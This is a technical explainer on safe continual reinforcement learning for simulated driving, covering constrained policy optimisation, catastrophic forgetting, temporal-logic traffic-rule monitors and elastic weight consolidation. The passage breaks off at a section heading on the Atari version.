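# Safe continual reinforcement learning for driving: keeping earlier safe behaviour through later training

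## What it means to stay safe while learning new tasks

Safe continual reinforcement learning aims to train an agent on a sequence of tasks so that it learns each new task, can still perform the earlier ones, and stays within its safety limits on all of them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Driving is a natural case because a developer would like to teach a car simple manoeuvres first and harder ones later.

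Suppose a simulated car learns to pass one parked vehicle without leaving the road, then trains on a street with three parked vehicles until it can pass them all. Back on the first street, it hits the single parked vehicle. The street and the rules are the same, but the later training has changed the car's neural network. In *Safety-Oriented Stability Biases for Continual Learning*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, Gaurav (2020) trained networks on similar streets, one after another, looking for a single network that could drive them all. Gaurav was less concerned about average performance than about what happens after a system passes a safety check, when further training might replace checked decisions with unchecked ones even if the average score stays level.

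### How the car learns

At each time step the agent observes a state, for example the car's position, speed and heading and whether it has left the road. It then chooses an action, such as a steering and acceleration command, and the environment returns a reward and the next state. An episode is one run from a starting state until the car arrives, crashes or reaches a time limit. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$. Here the policy is a neural network with weights $\theta$.

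A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) defines a task as one such process with fixed rules. A street with a different arrangement of parked cars is therefore a new task, even if the traffic law is the same.

Policy-gradient methods change $\theta$ directly. The agent drives for a while under its current policy, and for each action it took, the algorithm estimates an advantage $A_t$: how much better that action turned out than the policy's average behaviour from the same state. Let $p_t(\theta)$ be the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to the action the agent took at step $t$. Over a batch of $N$ steps, the update then follows

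$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} A_t\,\nabla_\theta \log p_t(\theta),$$

which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely. Driving data are expensive, so it is tempting to take many steps on the same batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that this often changed the policy so much that it wrecked it. Their remedy, PPO, maximises a clipped objective instead:

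$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}\left(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon_{\text{clip}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{clip}}\right) A_t\right)$$

The sum divided by $N$ is the average over the time steps in the batch, and $A_t$ is the same advantage as before. The ratio $\rho_t = p_t(\theta)/p_t(\theta_{\text{old}})$ compares the action's new probability with its probability under $\theta_{\text{old}}$, the weights used to collect the data. The clip function keeps that ratio between $1-\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ and $1+\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{clip}}$ is typically 0.2. With that value, if the old policy steered left with probability 0.50 and the advantage was positive, the objective stops growing once the new probability reaches 0.60. If the advantage was negative, it stops growing once the probability falls to 0.40. The minimum keeps the unclipped term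 whenever that term is lower, so a change in the wrong direction still counts in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit on the update.

The clip does not protect against forgetting. After each round of updates the new weights become $\theta_{\text{old}}$, so the clip restrains movement away from the last policy, not from the policy that finished an earlier task. Ten rounds that each cut an action's probability by 20% take it from 0.90 to about 0.10. All the data in those rounds also come from the current street, so nothing in the objective depends on what happens on the old one.

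### Cost, and two meanings of a limit

The simplest way to discourage crashes is to subtract something from the reward. Gaurav's environments do this, with a reward of −100 for a collision. The developer then has to guess a good exchange rate between crashes and everything else the reward measures, such as a quick trip. A constrained Markov decision process avoids the guess by keeping a separate account. In the standard definition, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, also use, the process has extra cost functions $C_1, \dots, C_m$ and a limit $d_i$ for each. A policy is allowed only if

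$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, C_i(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right] \le d_i \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 and shrinks later costs. The agent looks for the highest return among the allowed policies. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts this among the most popular formulations, and gives a practical reason: expected cost has the same mathematical form as expected reward, so methods built for one carry over to the other.

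The $\mathbb{E}$ in that formula matters for driving because it makes the limit a soft constraint, which the policy has to meet only on average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give the example of a policy with cost 0 in 90 episodes and cost 100 in the other 10. Its mean cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, although one episode in ten reaches four times the limit. They also tested five standard algorithms on three simulated robot-navigation tasks and found that the worst tenth of episodes averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. Most of those policies also exceeded the limit on average, so the range overstates what averaging alone can hide. The clearest example is the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues on one task, where the mean cost was 19 but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. That policy also barely performed the task, with a return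 of 2.9, while three of the other algorithms reached about 25.

A hard constraint is one that the policy must never break. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, write it as a probability:

$$\mathbb{P}_{\pi}\left[\exists\, t:\ c(s_t) > 0\right] = 0,$$

or in words, the chance of ever entering a state with a positive cost is zero. They name driving as a case that needs it, since a vehicle must never break speed or distance limits in safety-critical zones, and they object that a positive budget for catastrophic failures has no sensible meaning. The two formulations do meet at one point. Costs are never negative in their setting, so an expected cost of exactly zero implies that violations have probability zero.

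Engineers still soften constraints because, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains, allowing temporary violations ensures that the optimisation problem has a solution. If a door opens a metre in front of a moving car, there may be no action that keeps the required distance, and a controller that accepts only actions satisfying the constraint has nothing to output. Hard constraints are also difficult to confirm by testing. After a hundred episodes without a collision, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence.

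### Forgetting, stability and plasticity

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp loss of performance on earlier tasks caused by training on later ones. Researchers described it in small neural networks around 1990. It happens because one set of weights produces the behaviour on every street, so an update that improves driving on the third street also changes weights that driving on the first street depends on.

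Stability is a network's ability to keep what it has learned, and plasticity is its ability to learn something new. The tension between them is called the stability-plasticity dilemma, which *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by Carpenter and Grossberg in 1987. Early research on continual learning concentrated on stability, according to *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Plasticity can also fail. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) describes agents in which the changes left by earlier learning make further learning increasingly difficult. A method that learns nothing new can score perfectly on stability, so a fair test has to measure both abilities over the same stretch of training.

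Some losses on old tasks have a cause other than forgetting. Two streets may look identical to the car's sensors even though the free lane is on the left in one and on the right in the other. No single policy that acts on those observations alone can be right on both streets, even if it forgets nothing. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* distinguishes this kind of interference between objectives from forgetting. The distinction matters in practice because holding the old weights in place would not help the car on these streets, whereas a better sensor might.

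Khetarpal and colleagues doubt that an agent must remember everything. Someone who learned tennis as a child and never practised since may play badly decades later, but we would not call that person a failed learner. This argument is persuasive for skill but much weaker for safety. A car that forgets how to overtake briskly is merely slow, whereas forgetting to keep clear of parked vehicles makes it dangerous wherever vehicles are parked.

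### The formal definition

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, combine the two demands in a single problem. While the agent trains on the current task $\tau$, it should find the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ V_\pi^{(\tau)}(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad
\begin{cases}
V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s) \ \ge\ V_{\pi_\kappa^*}^{(\kappa)}(s) - \epsilon & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa,\\[4pt]
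V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s) \ \le\ d_j^{(\kappa)} & \text{for every earlier task } \kappa \text{, for } \kappa = \tau \text{, and every cost } j.
\end{cases}$$

$V_\pi^{(\kappa)}(s)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ on task $\kappa$ from state $s$, and $\pi_\kappa^*$ is the best policy the agent obtained when it trained on $\kappa$. The first condition allows the agent to lose at most $\epsilon$ of reward on each earlier task. (This $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for forgetting, not PPO's clip range.) $V_\pi^{C_j,(\kappa)}(s)$ is the expected discounted cost of type $j$, and the second condition keeps it under its limit on both the earlier tasks and the current one. Both conditions apply from every state.

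The cost condition is stricter than the reward condition. Reward on an old task may fall slightly below what the agent once achieved there, but the agent must stay within fixed cost limits, with no tolerance. This fits the tennis example fairly well, since some skill may fade while the safety limits stay the same. The definition does not guarantee that a policy meeting both conditions exists, and there might not be one for the two look-alike streets.

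A policy can meet the reward condition and still violate the cost condition. In an invented example, suppose the cost is 1 for an episode with a collision and 0 otherwise, the limit on the first street is 0.02, and there is no discounting. After training on that street alone, the car passes the parked vehicle slowly, never hits it, and averages a return of 60. With $\epsilon = 5$, every later policy must average at least 55 there. The car then trains on the three-vehicle street, where it learns to drive faster and cut closer. Back on the first street, it gets a return of 70 in 90% of episodes, but in the other 10% it hits the parked vehicle and gets 0. Its average return of 63 meets the reward condition, but its average cost of 0.10 exceeds the limit.

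| On the first street | Requirement | Before later training | After later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | at least 55 | 60 | 63 |
| Collisions per episode | at most 0.02 | 0 | 0.10 |

Measured by reward, the car has forgotten nothing and has improved slightly, yet it collides at five times the permitted rate. Including a collision penalty in the reward reduces this mismatch but does not remove it. If each collision gave a return of −100 and the car collided in 5 episodes out of 100, its average return would be 61.5, still well above 55, even though its collision rate would be two and a half times the cost limit.

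Coursey and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained a simulated robot to run under a speed limit while its legs were removed and restored. Plain PPO and a variant that enforces a cost limit had the same reward-based forgetting score, 0.242, but their total costs were about 7,368 and 577, respectively. Those totals cover all of training, so they don't isolate what happened when the robot returned to an old task, but they do show that a reward-based forgetting score is a poor measure of violations.

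Coursey and colleagues assume that tasks change abruptly and substantially, that the agent knows when a change happens, that the safety constraints are soft, and that forgetting is the main difficulty, ahead of problems such as lost plasticity. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, depends on known task boundaries to determine when to record those weights. These boundaries are much less obvious on a real road, where rain may set in over ten minutes or traffic thicken over an hour. Coursey and colleagues expect such gradual shifts to make adapting easier but detecting the change harder. The soft-constraint assumption suits driving least well, given what Wagner and colleagues say about vehicles. Setting every $d_j^{(\kappa)}$ to zero would make the constraints in the definition hard, but Coursey and colleagues leave methods for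 that case as an open problem.

A sequence of streets from easy to hard is a curriculum. In an ordinary curriculum, the easy streets only prepare the policy for the hardest one, and the developer tests the final policy only there. Safe continual learning adds two requirements. First, the final policy must still meet the reward and cost conditions on every earlier street. Second, the conditions apply at every epoch of training, so a policy that breaks a limit halfway through the second street has failed even if it recovers later. Wagner and colleagues drop the second requirement because they assume that training happens in simulation, where a crash harms nobody, and a developer of driving software could reasonably do the same. The first requirement is harder to drop. Gaurav tested for it by counting how many of the streets a policy could solve, but this measure is based on reward and accounts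 for collisions only through the −100 penalty.

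## How temporal-logic safety rules enter driving training

A simulator can detect a collision from the current state alone. Violations of many traffic rules are harder to detect because the rules concern the order of events. For example, a driver must stop before entering certain junctions, and a car halfway across one looks the same whether or not it stopped first. Temporal logic is a formal language for rules of this kind. An engineer writes the rule as a formula, and a program called a monitor checks the car's behaviour against it as the car drives.

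### Propositions and operators

The smallest parts of a formula are propositions, true-or-false statements about the current state. The examples below use *collided*, *out of bounds*, *in junction* and *stopped*. Here *stopped* means standing still at the stop line, so it is never true inside the junction. An episode becomes a trace, which lists the propositions that are true at each step. "And", "or" and "not" combine propositions within a step, and temporal operators connect one step with another.

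Linear temporal logic (LTL) began as a language for computer programs that run without end. Driving episodes do end, and De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), set out what the operators mean in that case:

| Operator | When it holds at step $i$ |
|---|---|
| next, $\mathsf{X}\,\varphi$ | step $i$ is not the last, and $\varphi$ holds at step $i+1$ |
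| until, $\varphi\,\mathsf{U}\,\psi$ | $\psi$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $\varphi$ holds at every step from $i$ to $j-1$ |
| eventually, $\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step |
| always, $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step |

In a finite episode, any "next" formula is false at the last step because no step follows. The formula $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{X}\,\neg\textit{collided}$ looks like a reasonable way to forbid collisions from the second step on, but it is false for every episode, even one without collisions. Nested operators can also lose their usual meaning. On an endless trace, $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\textit{stopped}$ requires the car to be stopped infinitely often, but on a finite one, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out for formulas of this shape, it requires only that the car be stopped at the last step.

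### Two rules on a six-step trace

The first rule is an invariant, a condition that must hold at every step:

$$\text{Rule 1:}\quad \mathsf{G}\,(\neg\textit{collided} \wedge \neg\textit{out of bounds})$$

The second rule has memory. The car must not enter the junction until it has stopped:

$$\text{Rule 2:}\quad (\neg\textit{in junction}\ \mathsf{U}\ \textit{stopped})\ \vee\ \mathsf{G}\,\neg\textit{in junction}$$

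The part after "or" covers a car that never reaches the junction. Without it, an episode that timed out on the approach road would count as a violation, because "until" requires the stop to happen.

A monitor can check rule 2 with a finite automaton, which is a set of states with instructions for moving between them. *Waiting* is the starting state:

```
                 stopped
   WAITING  ---------------->  CLEARED
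      |
      |  in junction
      v
   BROKEN
```

If a step matches no arrow, the automaton stays in its current state. The same construction also applies beyond junctions. According to *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), every formula of the finite-trace logic has an equivalent deterministic automaton, in which the current state and the propositions at each step determine exactly one next state.

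In the following invented trace, the car stops correctly, crosses the junction and then runs off the road.

| Step | What the car does | True propositions | Rule 1 | Rule 2 automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches | none | holds so far | waiting |
| 1 | brakes | none | holds so far | waiting |
| 2 | stands at the line | *stopped* | holds so far | cleared |
| 3 | moves off | none | holds so far | cleared |
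| 4 | enters the junction | *in junction* | holds so far | cleared |
| 5 | leaves the road | *out of bounds* | broken | cleared |

Rule 2 holds because *stopped* is true at step 2 and *in junction* is false at steps 0 and 1. The monitor can determine this at step 2, three steps before the episode ends. It can report a breach of rule 1 immediately, but can confirm compliance only when the episode is over.

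Now suppose the car rolls past the line at walking pace in step 2 and is otherwise in the same position at step 4, with the same speed and heading. The automaton is still waiting when the car enters the junction, so it moves to *broken*. The propositions at step 4 are the same in both traces, yet only the second entry is a violation. (The automaton is also too simple for a longer drive. Once it reaches *cleared* it stays there, so a second junction would go unchecked unless the engineer added a way back to *waiting*.)

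The propositions involve choices that the formula does not show. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), turned German junction law into formulas with the help of court decisions and lawyers. Their stop-sign rule applies whenever a car passes the line, and requires the car to have stood still in front of the line for three seconds at some earlier time. A car counts as standing still if its speed is within 0.1 metres per second of zero. In recorded traffic at two German junctions, about 90% of vehicles met the rule, but most of them never passed a stop sign, so the share among drivers who did must have been lower. Many rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just after it. With a looser speed threshold, some of these violations would have counted as lawful stops, even though the formula would be the same.

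### Why the agent needs the automaton's state

At step 3 the car is just short of the junction and moving slowly. It should go if it has already stopped and brake if it has not. A policy that receives only position, speed and heading must give the same action probabilities in both cases, and more training cannot change that. Suppose an unlawful entry carries a penalty of 1 and half of the episodes that reach this state included a stop. The average penalty for entering from here is then 0.5, and on average the update discourages lawful and unlawful entries equally.

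Temporal-logic objectives typically call for a policy that depends on the whole history, as *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives* (2024) explains, but the automaton's state can stand in for that history. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, define the combined process. Its state is a pair $(s, q)$, where $s$ is the environment's state and $q$ the automaton's. After action $a$,

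$$s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s, a), \qquad q' = \Delta(q, L(s')),$$

where $P$ gives the environment's transition probabilities, $L(s')$ is the set of propositions true in the new state, and $\Delta$ is the automaton's transition rule. The policy becomes $\pi(a \mid s, q)$, and whether the next step breaks the rule depends only on the current pair and the action.

Hasanbeig and colleagues also identify sinks, which are groups of automaton states from which no continuation can satisfy the formula. *Broken* is a sink. Because the automaton is small, an algorithm can find its sinks in advance, along with the propositions that would lead to them on the next step.

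Rule 1 needs no extra input, because the current state alone shows whether the car has collided or left the road. Rules with memory add only a modest number of inputs. Ten rules with three automaton states each add thirty if the network receives one indicator per state. But those indicators can form up to 59,049 combinations, and training may visit only a small fraction of them.

### WiseMove: checking rules at every training step

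*WiseMove* (Lee, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2019) presents a software framework that puts such a monitor inside the training loop. Gaurav, one of four authors who contributed equally to the paper, later built the parked-car streets on a version of the framework.

In its test scenario, the learning car must cross a simulated junction among up to six other vehicles, all of which have to stop completely in a marked region. WiseMove splits the driving between two levels. Five networks each learn one manoeuvre (keep lane, stop, wait, follow, change lane), and a high-level network learns which manoeuvre to use. The verifier updates its verdict on each formula at every time step. Three of the traffic rules are:

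- once in the stop region, stay there until the car has stopped;
- be in the intersection only if it is clear;
- stay out of the intersection until the car has the highest priority.

The first rule depends on whether the car has already stopped in the stop region. WiseMove tracks this with a manually defined variable, `has_stopped_in_stop_region`, which is part of the car's observation and does the same job as the *waiting* and *cleared* states.

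When a check fails, the episode ends and the agent receives a large negative reward, as it does after a collision. The manoeuvre networks and the high-level network both learn from this penalty. Formulas also act as preconditions, which remove a manoeuvre from the high-level network's options when it would make no sense, such as changing lanes in the stop region.

Extra formulas made the manoeuvres much easier to learn. After 100,000 training steps, the stopping manoeuvre succeeded in an average of 94.0 out of 100 episodes with the extra formulas and 45.7 without them, across ten independent training runs. The waiting manoeuvre succeeded in 93.8 with them and 0 without. This gain cannot be attributed to safety rules alone, because some of the extra formulas had another purpose, such as forbidding the car to stand still so that it would explore.

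Lee and colleagues checked the rules at every step of training. The monitor detected breaches reliably, but the penalty made them less likely without eliminating them. When the complete system ran with the high-level network in charge and no search, 89.7% of episodes succeeded, 4.24% ended in a traffic-rule violation and 4.41% in a collision. A search that simulated possible futures before each choice reduced violations to 0.60% and collisions to 1.40%. Part of that improvement comes from the choice of network, because every run with search used one that already succeeded 92% of the time.

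### Ending the episode or charging a cost

Ending the episode when a rule is broken is simple and gives a clear signal, but discounting shrinks the penalty. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of 100 that lies 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 now. WiseMove's step-by-step reward is itself a penalty for speed and position errors, so ending early also avoids further penalties. If the final penalty were too small, breaking a rule early could give a higher return than a long drive with many such errors.

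If an episode ends at any breach, the agent also learns nothing about what to do afterwards. *CaT* (2024), a study of legged robots, makes this objection and adds that such endings can make the agent too cautious to explore. It instead cuts off future reward with a probability proportional to the size of the breach, so the agent can usually continue and recover from a slight one. A driving agent also needs practice at recovering when it drifts a few centimetres over a lane line, though the argument is much weaker for collisions.

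The other approach keeps the episode running and records a cost. A Lagrange multiplier $\mu \ge 0$ then sets the price of that cost. The agent maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \mu\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

where $J_R$ is the expected return, $J_C$ the expected cost and $d$ the limit. After each policy update, the algorithm adjusts the price using the measured cost $\hat J_C$ and a step size $\alpha$:

$$\mu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \mu + \alpha(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

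With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $d = 0.02$, a measured cost of 0.12 raises the multiplier by 0.01. A cost of zero lowers it by 0.002, so five such updates undo that increase. The algorithm searches for the weight on cost, relative to reward, that the developer would otherwise have to guess.

The search for a multiplier can go badly. In a simulated arena, *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) imposed an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, and the multiplier kept growing until learning collapsed. For driving, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) traces swings in both tracking error and unsafe behaviour to a multiplier that rises too quickly after violations and inflates the gradients. That evidence comes from one random seed and from a paper that proposes a rival method, so it shows that the problem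 can occur but not how often.

### PPO-LTL: from formula to cost

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connect temporal logic to the second approach. Their method, PPO-LTL, appeared in March 2026 and works as follows:

1. A program compiles each formula into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. This type of automaton can also handle endless traces, which it accepts if they visit certain states infinitely often.
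2. At each step, a labelling function determines which propositions are true, and every automaton moves accordingly.
3. If a move amounts to a violation, the monitor emits a cost, with a larger weight for more serious rules. The cost of a goal such as "eventually reach the destination" stays high until the car gets there.
4. PPO replaces its usual advantage with $\hat A_r - \sum_k \mu_k \hat A_c^{(k)}$, the reward advantage minus the priced cost advantages.
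5. The multipliers change by the update rule above.

In the driving tests, the network also receives the automaton's state, with one indicator for each possible state. With monitoring, training took 1% longer than plain PPO in the driving simulator and 4% longer in the robot test.

As with any such method, the monitor can enforce only the rules the engineer wrote. One of the paper's examples is $\mathsf{G}(\textit{intersection} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\textit{green})$, which requires the light to be green at some point after the car enters an intersection. A car that enters on red satisfies this rule as long as the light later turns green.

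The driving experiment used one town in CARLA, an open simulator, with 100,000 training steps and three random seeds. Zhang and colleagues ran a strict variant (A), a looser variant (B), and PPO-Lagrangian, which uses a multiplier without temporal logic. The figures after ± show the spread across seeds.

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed | Number of collisions | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
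| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 | 8.0 | – |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.233 ± 0.089 | 0.077 ± 0.051 | 103.0 | 0.00 |
| PPO-LTL A (limit 0.02) | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 | 154.3 | 0.25 |
| PPO-LTL B (limit 0.1) | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 | 10.0 | 0.08 |

The paper's headline result is that variant A's collision rate is 45% below plain PPO's. This is weak evidence, because there were only three seeds and the spreads are nearly as large as the difference. Variant A also had a higher number of collisions, at 154.3 compared with 8.0 for PPO. Zhang and colleagues define violation rate as violations divided by steps, but PPO's 8.0 collisions over an average length of 4,030 steps would give about 0.002, not the reported 0.262. The two columns must measure different things, and Zhang and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Variant A also finished well above its cost limit.

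Variant B's gain in route completion is the more convincing one, since 0.236 is far above PPO's 0.013 and the spread is small, but the car still covered less than a quarter of its route. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from temporal logic. A version that penalised only collisions, with no temporal rules, completed 0.269 of the route with a collision rate of 0.193, although its route completion varied widely between seeds (± 0.297). PPO-LTL without its collision rule had a collision rate of 0.159, slightly below variant B's.

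The second test, ZonesEnv, is a robot-navigation task with rules such as "avoid blue until green", run for 200,000 steps, again with three seeds. Variants A and B hit walls at rates of 4.3% and 4.7%, against 3.7% for plain PPO, and earned similar rewards to PPO. PPO-Lagrangian earned the highest reward, 23.23, with a wall-hit rate of 6.0%. A version with a shield, which replaces unsafe actions at runtime, hit walls 12.0% of the time. Wall hits don't measure breaches of the colour-order rules, and for those breaches the paper gives only PPO-Lagrangian's cost, 56.98, and no figure for PPO-LTL. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the automaton helped with the rules that require one.

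### Grading a breach

The monitors described so far output only yes or no, apart from the fixed weights that PPO-LTL attaches to rules. Signal temporal logic (STL) uses measured quantities to compute a score, called robustness. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) explains that a positive score means the behaviour satisfies the rule, a negative score means it breaks the rule, and the size shows by how much. For the rule "always stay at least 2 metres from parked cars", the score at each step is the gap in metres minus 2, and "always" takes the lowest score in the episode. Gaps of 5, 2.4, 1.9 and 4 metres give −0.1. If the third gap were 0.3 metres, the score would be −1.7. When a rule joins two conditions with "and", its score is the lower of their two scores, so if one condition measures distance and the other speed, the engineer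 first has to put metres and kilometres per hour on a common scale.

Peiss, Wohlgemuth and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-Based Autonomous Driving with Traffic-Rule-Enhanced Curriculum Learning*, used such scores to train a PPO agent on recorded German motorway traffic, with a curriculum that gradually increased traffic density. They scaled the scores for safe distance, unnecessary braking and the speed limit to between −1 and 1, then gave them to the agent as both inputs and rewards. They found that this stabilised training and helped the agent reach its goals. Benchmarks such as *ScenicRules* (2026) use the same scores to assess driving against rules.

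A graded score still requires memory, because a minimum over the episode depends on earlier steps. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) handles this by adding automaton states and clocks to the agent's state. It also avoids maximising average robustness, since a few excellent episodes can hide many violations. If nine episodes score −0.1 and the tenth scores 5, the average is a positive 0.41, even though the agent broke the rule in nine episodes.

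### What later training changes

The monitor for rule 2 is a three-state program outside the neural network, so gradient updates cannot alter it. If the car learns to stop at junctions and then trains on streets that have parked cars but no junctions, it may no longer obey the rule when it returns to junctions, even though the monitor will still detect an unlawful entry.

On the new streets, *in junction* is never true, so the automaton stays in *waiting* and the cost of rule 2 is zero at every step. The training data contain nothing about stopping at junctions. If the multiplier for that rule was 0.5 when the car left the first street, it reaches zero after 250 updates with the step size and limit used above. A terminal penalty is no better, because the event that triggers it never occurs on these streets.

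Including the automaton's state as an input protects the old behaviour only slightly. A first-layer weight's gradient is proportional to its input, and the indicator for *cleared* is zero throughout the new streets, so the weights attached to that indicator receive no gradient. But the later layers, which turn the signal into braking or driving on, keep changing with every update. The network can therefore receive correct information about whether the car has stopped and still output the wrong action.

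After each stage of training, a developer can measure this loss by running the current policy on the old street and counting violations with the fixed monitor, without relying on reward. Preventing the loss requires the training objective on the new street to include a term that still depends on the old street, either through stored experience or through the weights that worked there.

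## How elastic weight consolidation is added to PPO

When training on a street ends, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) stores a copy of the network's weights and an importance value for each one. To help the network retain what it learned on that street, EWC adds a penalty to the objective during later training. The penalty grows as a weight moves away from its stored value, and grows faster for important weights. Because the penalty uses only these stored values, the developer can delete the driving data from the old street.

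*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation and compared its penalty to a spring that ties each weight to its old value. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on several scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. Equally stiff springs preserved much of the first task but left the network too little freedom to learn the second. When each spring's stiffness depended on how important the weight was to earlier tasks, the network learned both.

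### Deriving the penalty

The original justification uses Bayes' rule. Suppose a network learns task A from data $D_A$. The posterior $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ then describes how plausible each setting of the weights is, given those data. When task B arrives, this posterior becomes the prior:

$$\log p(\theta \mid D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B \mid \theta) + \log p(\theta \mid D_A) + \text{constant}.$$

The term with $D_B$ is the ordinary training objective for task B. The term $\log p(\theta \mid D_A)$ contains everything the network learned from task A, but it is too complicated to compute for a neural network. EWC therefore uses the Laplace approximation, which approximates $p(\theta \mid D_A)$ with a Gaussian centred on $\theta^*_A$, the weights at the end of task A. The logarithm of a Gaussian is quadratic, so this term becomes a quadratic penalty on the distance from $\theta^*_A$. Huszár (2017),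 in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, explains that the penalty's strength comes from the curvature of the old loss, which is roughly the number of old data points times the Fisher information. EWC replaces that number with an adjustable coefficient, lambda.

This argument applies only loosely to PPO. It assumes that the training objective is the log-probability of a data set and that training on task A reached a local optimum. PPO's clipped objective is not a log-probability, and training on a street may end before the policy reaches an optimum. Gaurav also motivates EWC using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. This version applies to a policy without either assumption.

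Let $\theta^*$ be the weights at the end of the old street and $\Delta = \theta - \theta^*$ the change since then. In a state $s$, the divergence between the old and new action probabilities is

$$D(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\theta^*}(a \mid s)\,\log \frac{\pi_{\theta^*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s)}.$$

It is zero when $\Delta = 0$ and can never be negative, so $\Delta = 0$ is a minimum and the slope there is zero as well. The first term that survives in a Taylor expansion is therefore the quadratic one:

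$$D(s) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F(s)\,\Delta, \qquad F(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\theta^*}(a \mid s)\; g_a\, g_a^\top, \qquad g_a = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big|_{\theta = \theta^*}.$$

The average of $F(s)$ over states from the old street is the Fisher information matrix $F$. It measures how sensitive the action probabilities are to the weights.

A policy with two actions shows what the numbers look like. Suppose the network outputs a single score $z$, and the car brakes with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and otherwise drives on. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-p$ for braking and $-p$ for driving on. Weighting the squares by the probabilities gives

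$$F_z = p\,(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,p^2 = p\,(1-p).$$

The Fisher value is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.0099 at $p = 0.99$, about 25 times smaller, because the same change in $z$ has less effect when the braking probability is already close to 1. Raising $z$ by 0.1 moves the probability from 0.500 to 0.525 in the first case, but only from 0.990 to 0.991 in the second. For a weight that multiplies an input $x$ to produce $z$, the Fisher value is $x^2 p(1-p)$.

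The quadratic approximation is accurate only near the old weights. For the confident policy to drop to a 50% chance of each action, $z$ has to fall by about 4.6. The true divergence is then 0.64, but the quadratic formula gives 0.10, about a sixth of that. EWC therefore puts only a small penalty on undoing a near-certain decision to brake, which is one way its Fisher values can fail to reflect what matters for safety.

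A network with 10,000 weights has a Fisher matrix with 100 million entries. EWC keeps only the 10,000 on the diagonal, which leaves

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta^*_j)^2 .$$

Using only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix leaves out interactions between weights. Suppose $z = w_1 + w_2$ and $p = 0.5$. If both weights rise by 0.1, the full matrix gives a divergence of 0.005, but the diagonal gives 0.0025. If one rises by 0.1 and the other falls by 0.1, the policy does not change, but the diagonal still gives 0.0025. The penalty can therefore be too weak against some changes and block others that would do no harm.

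### The original Atari version

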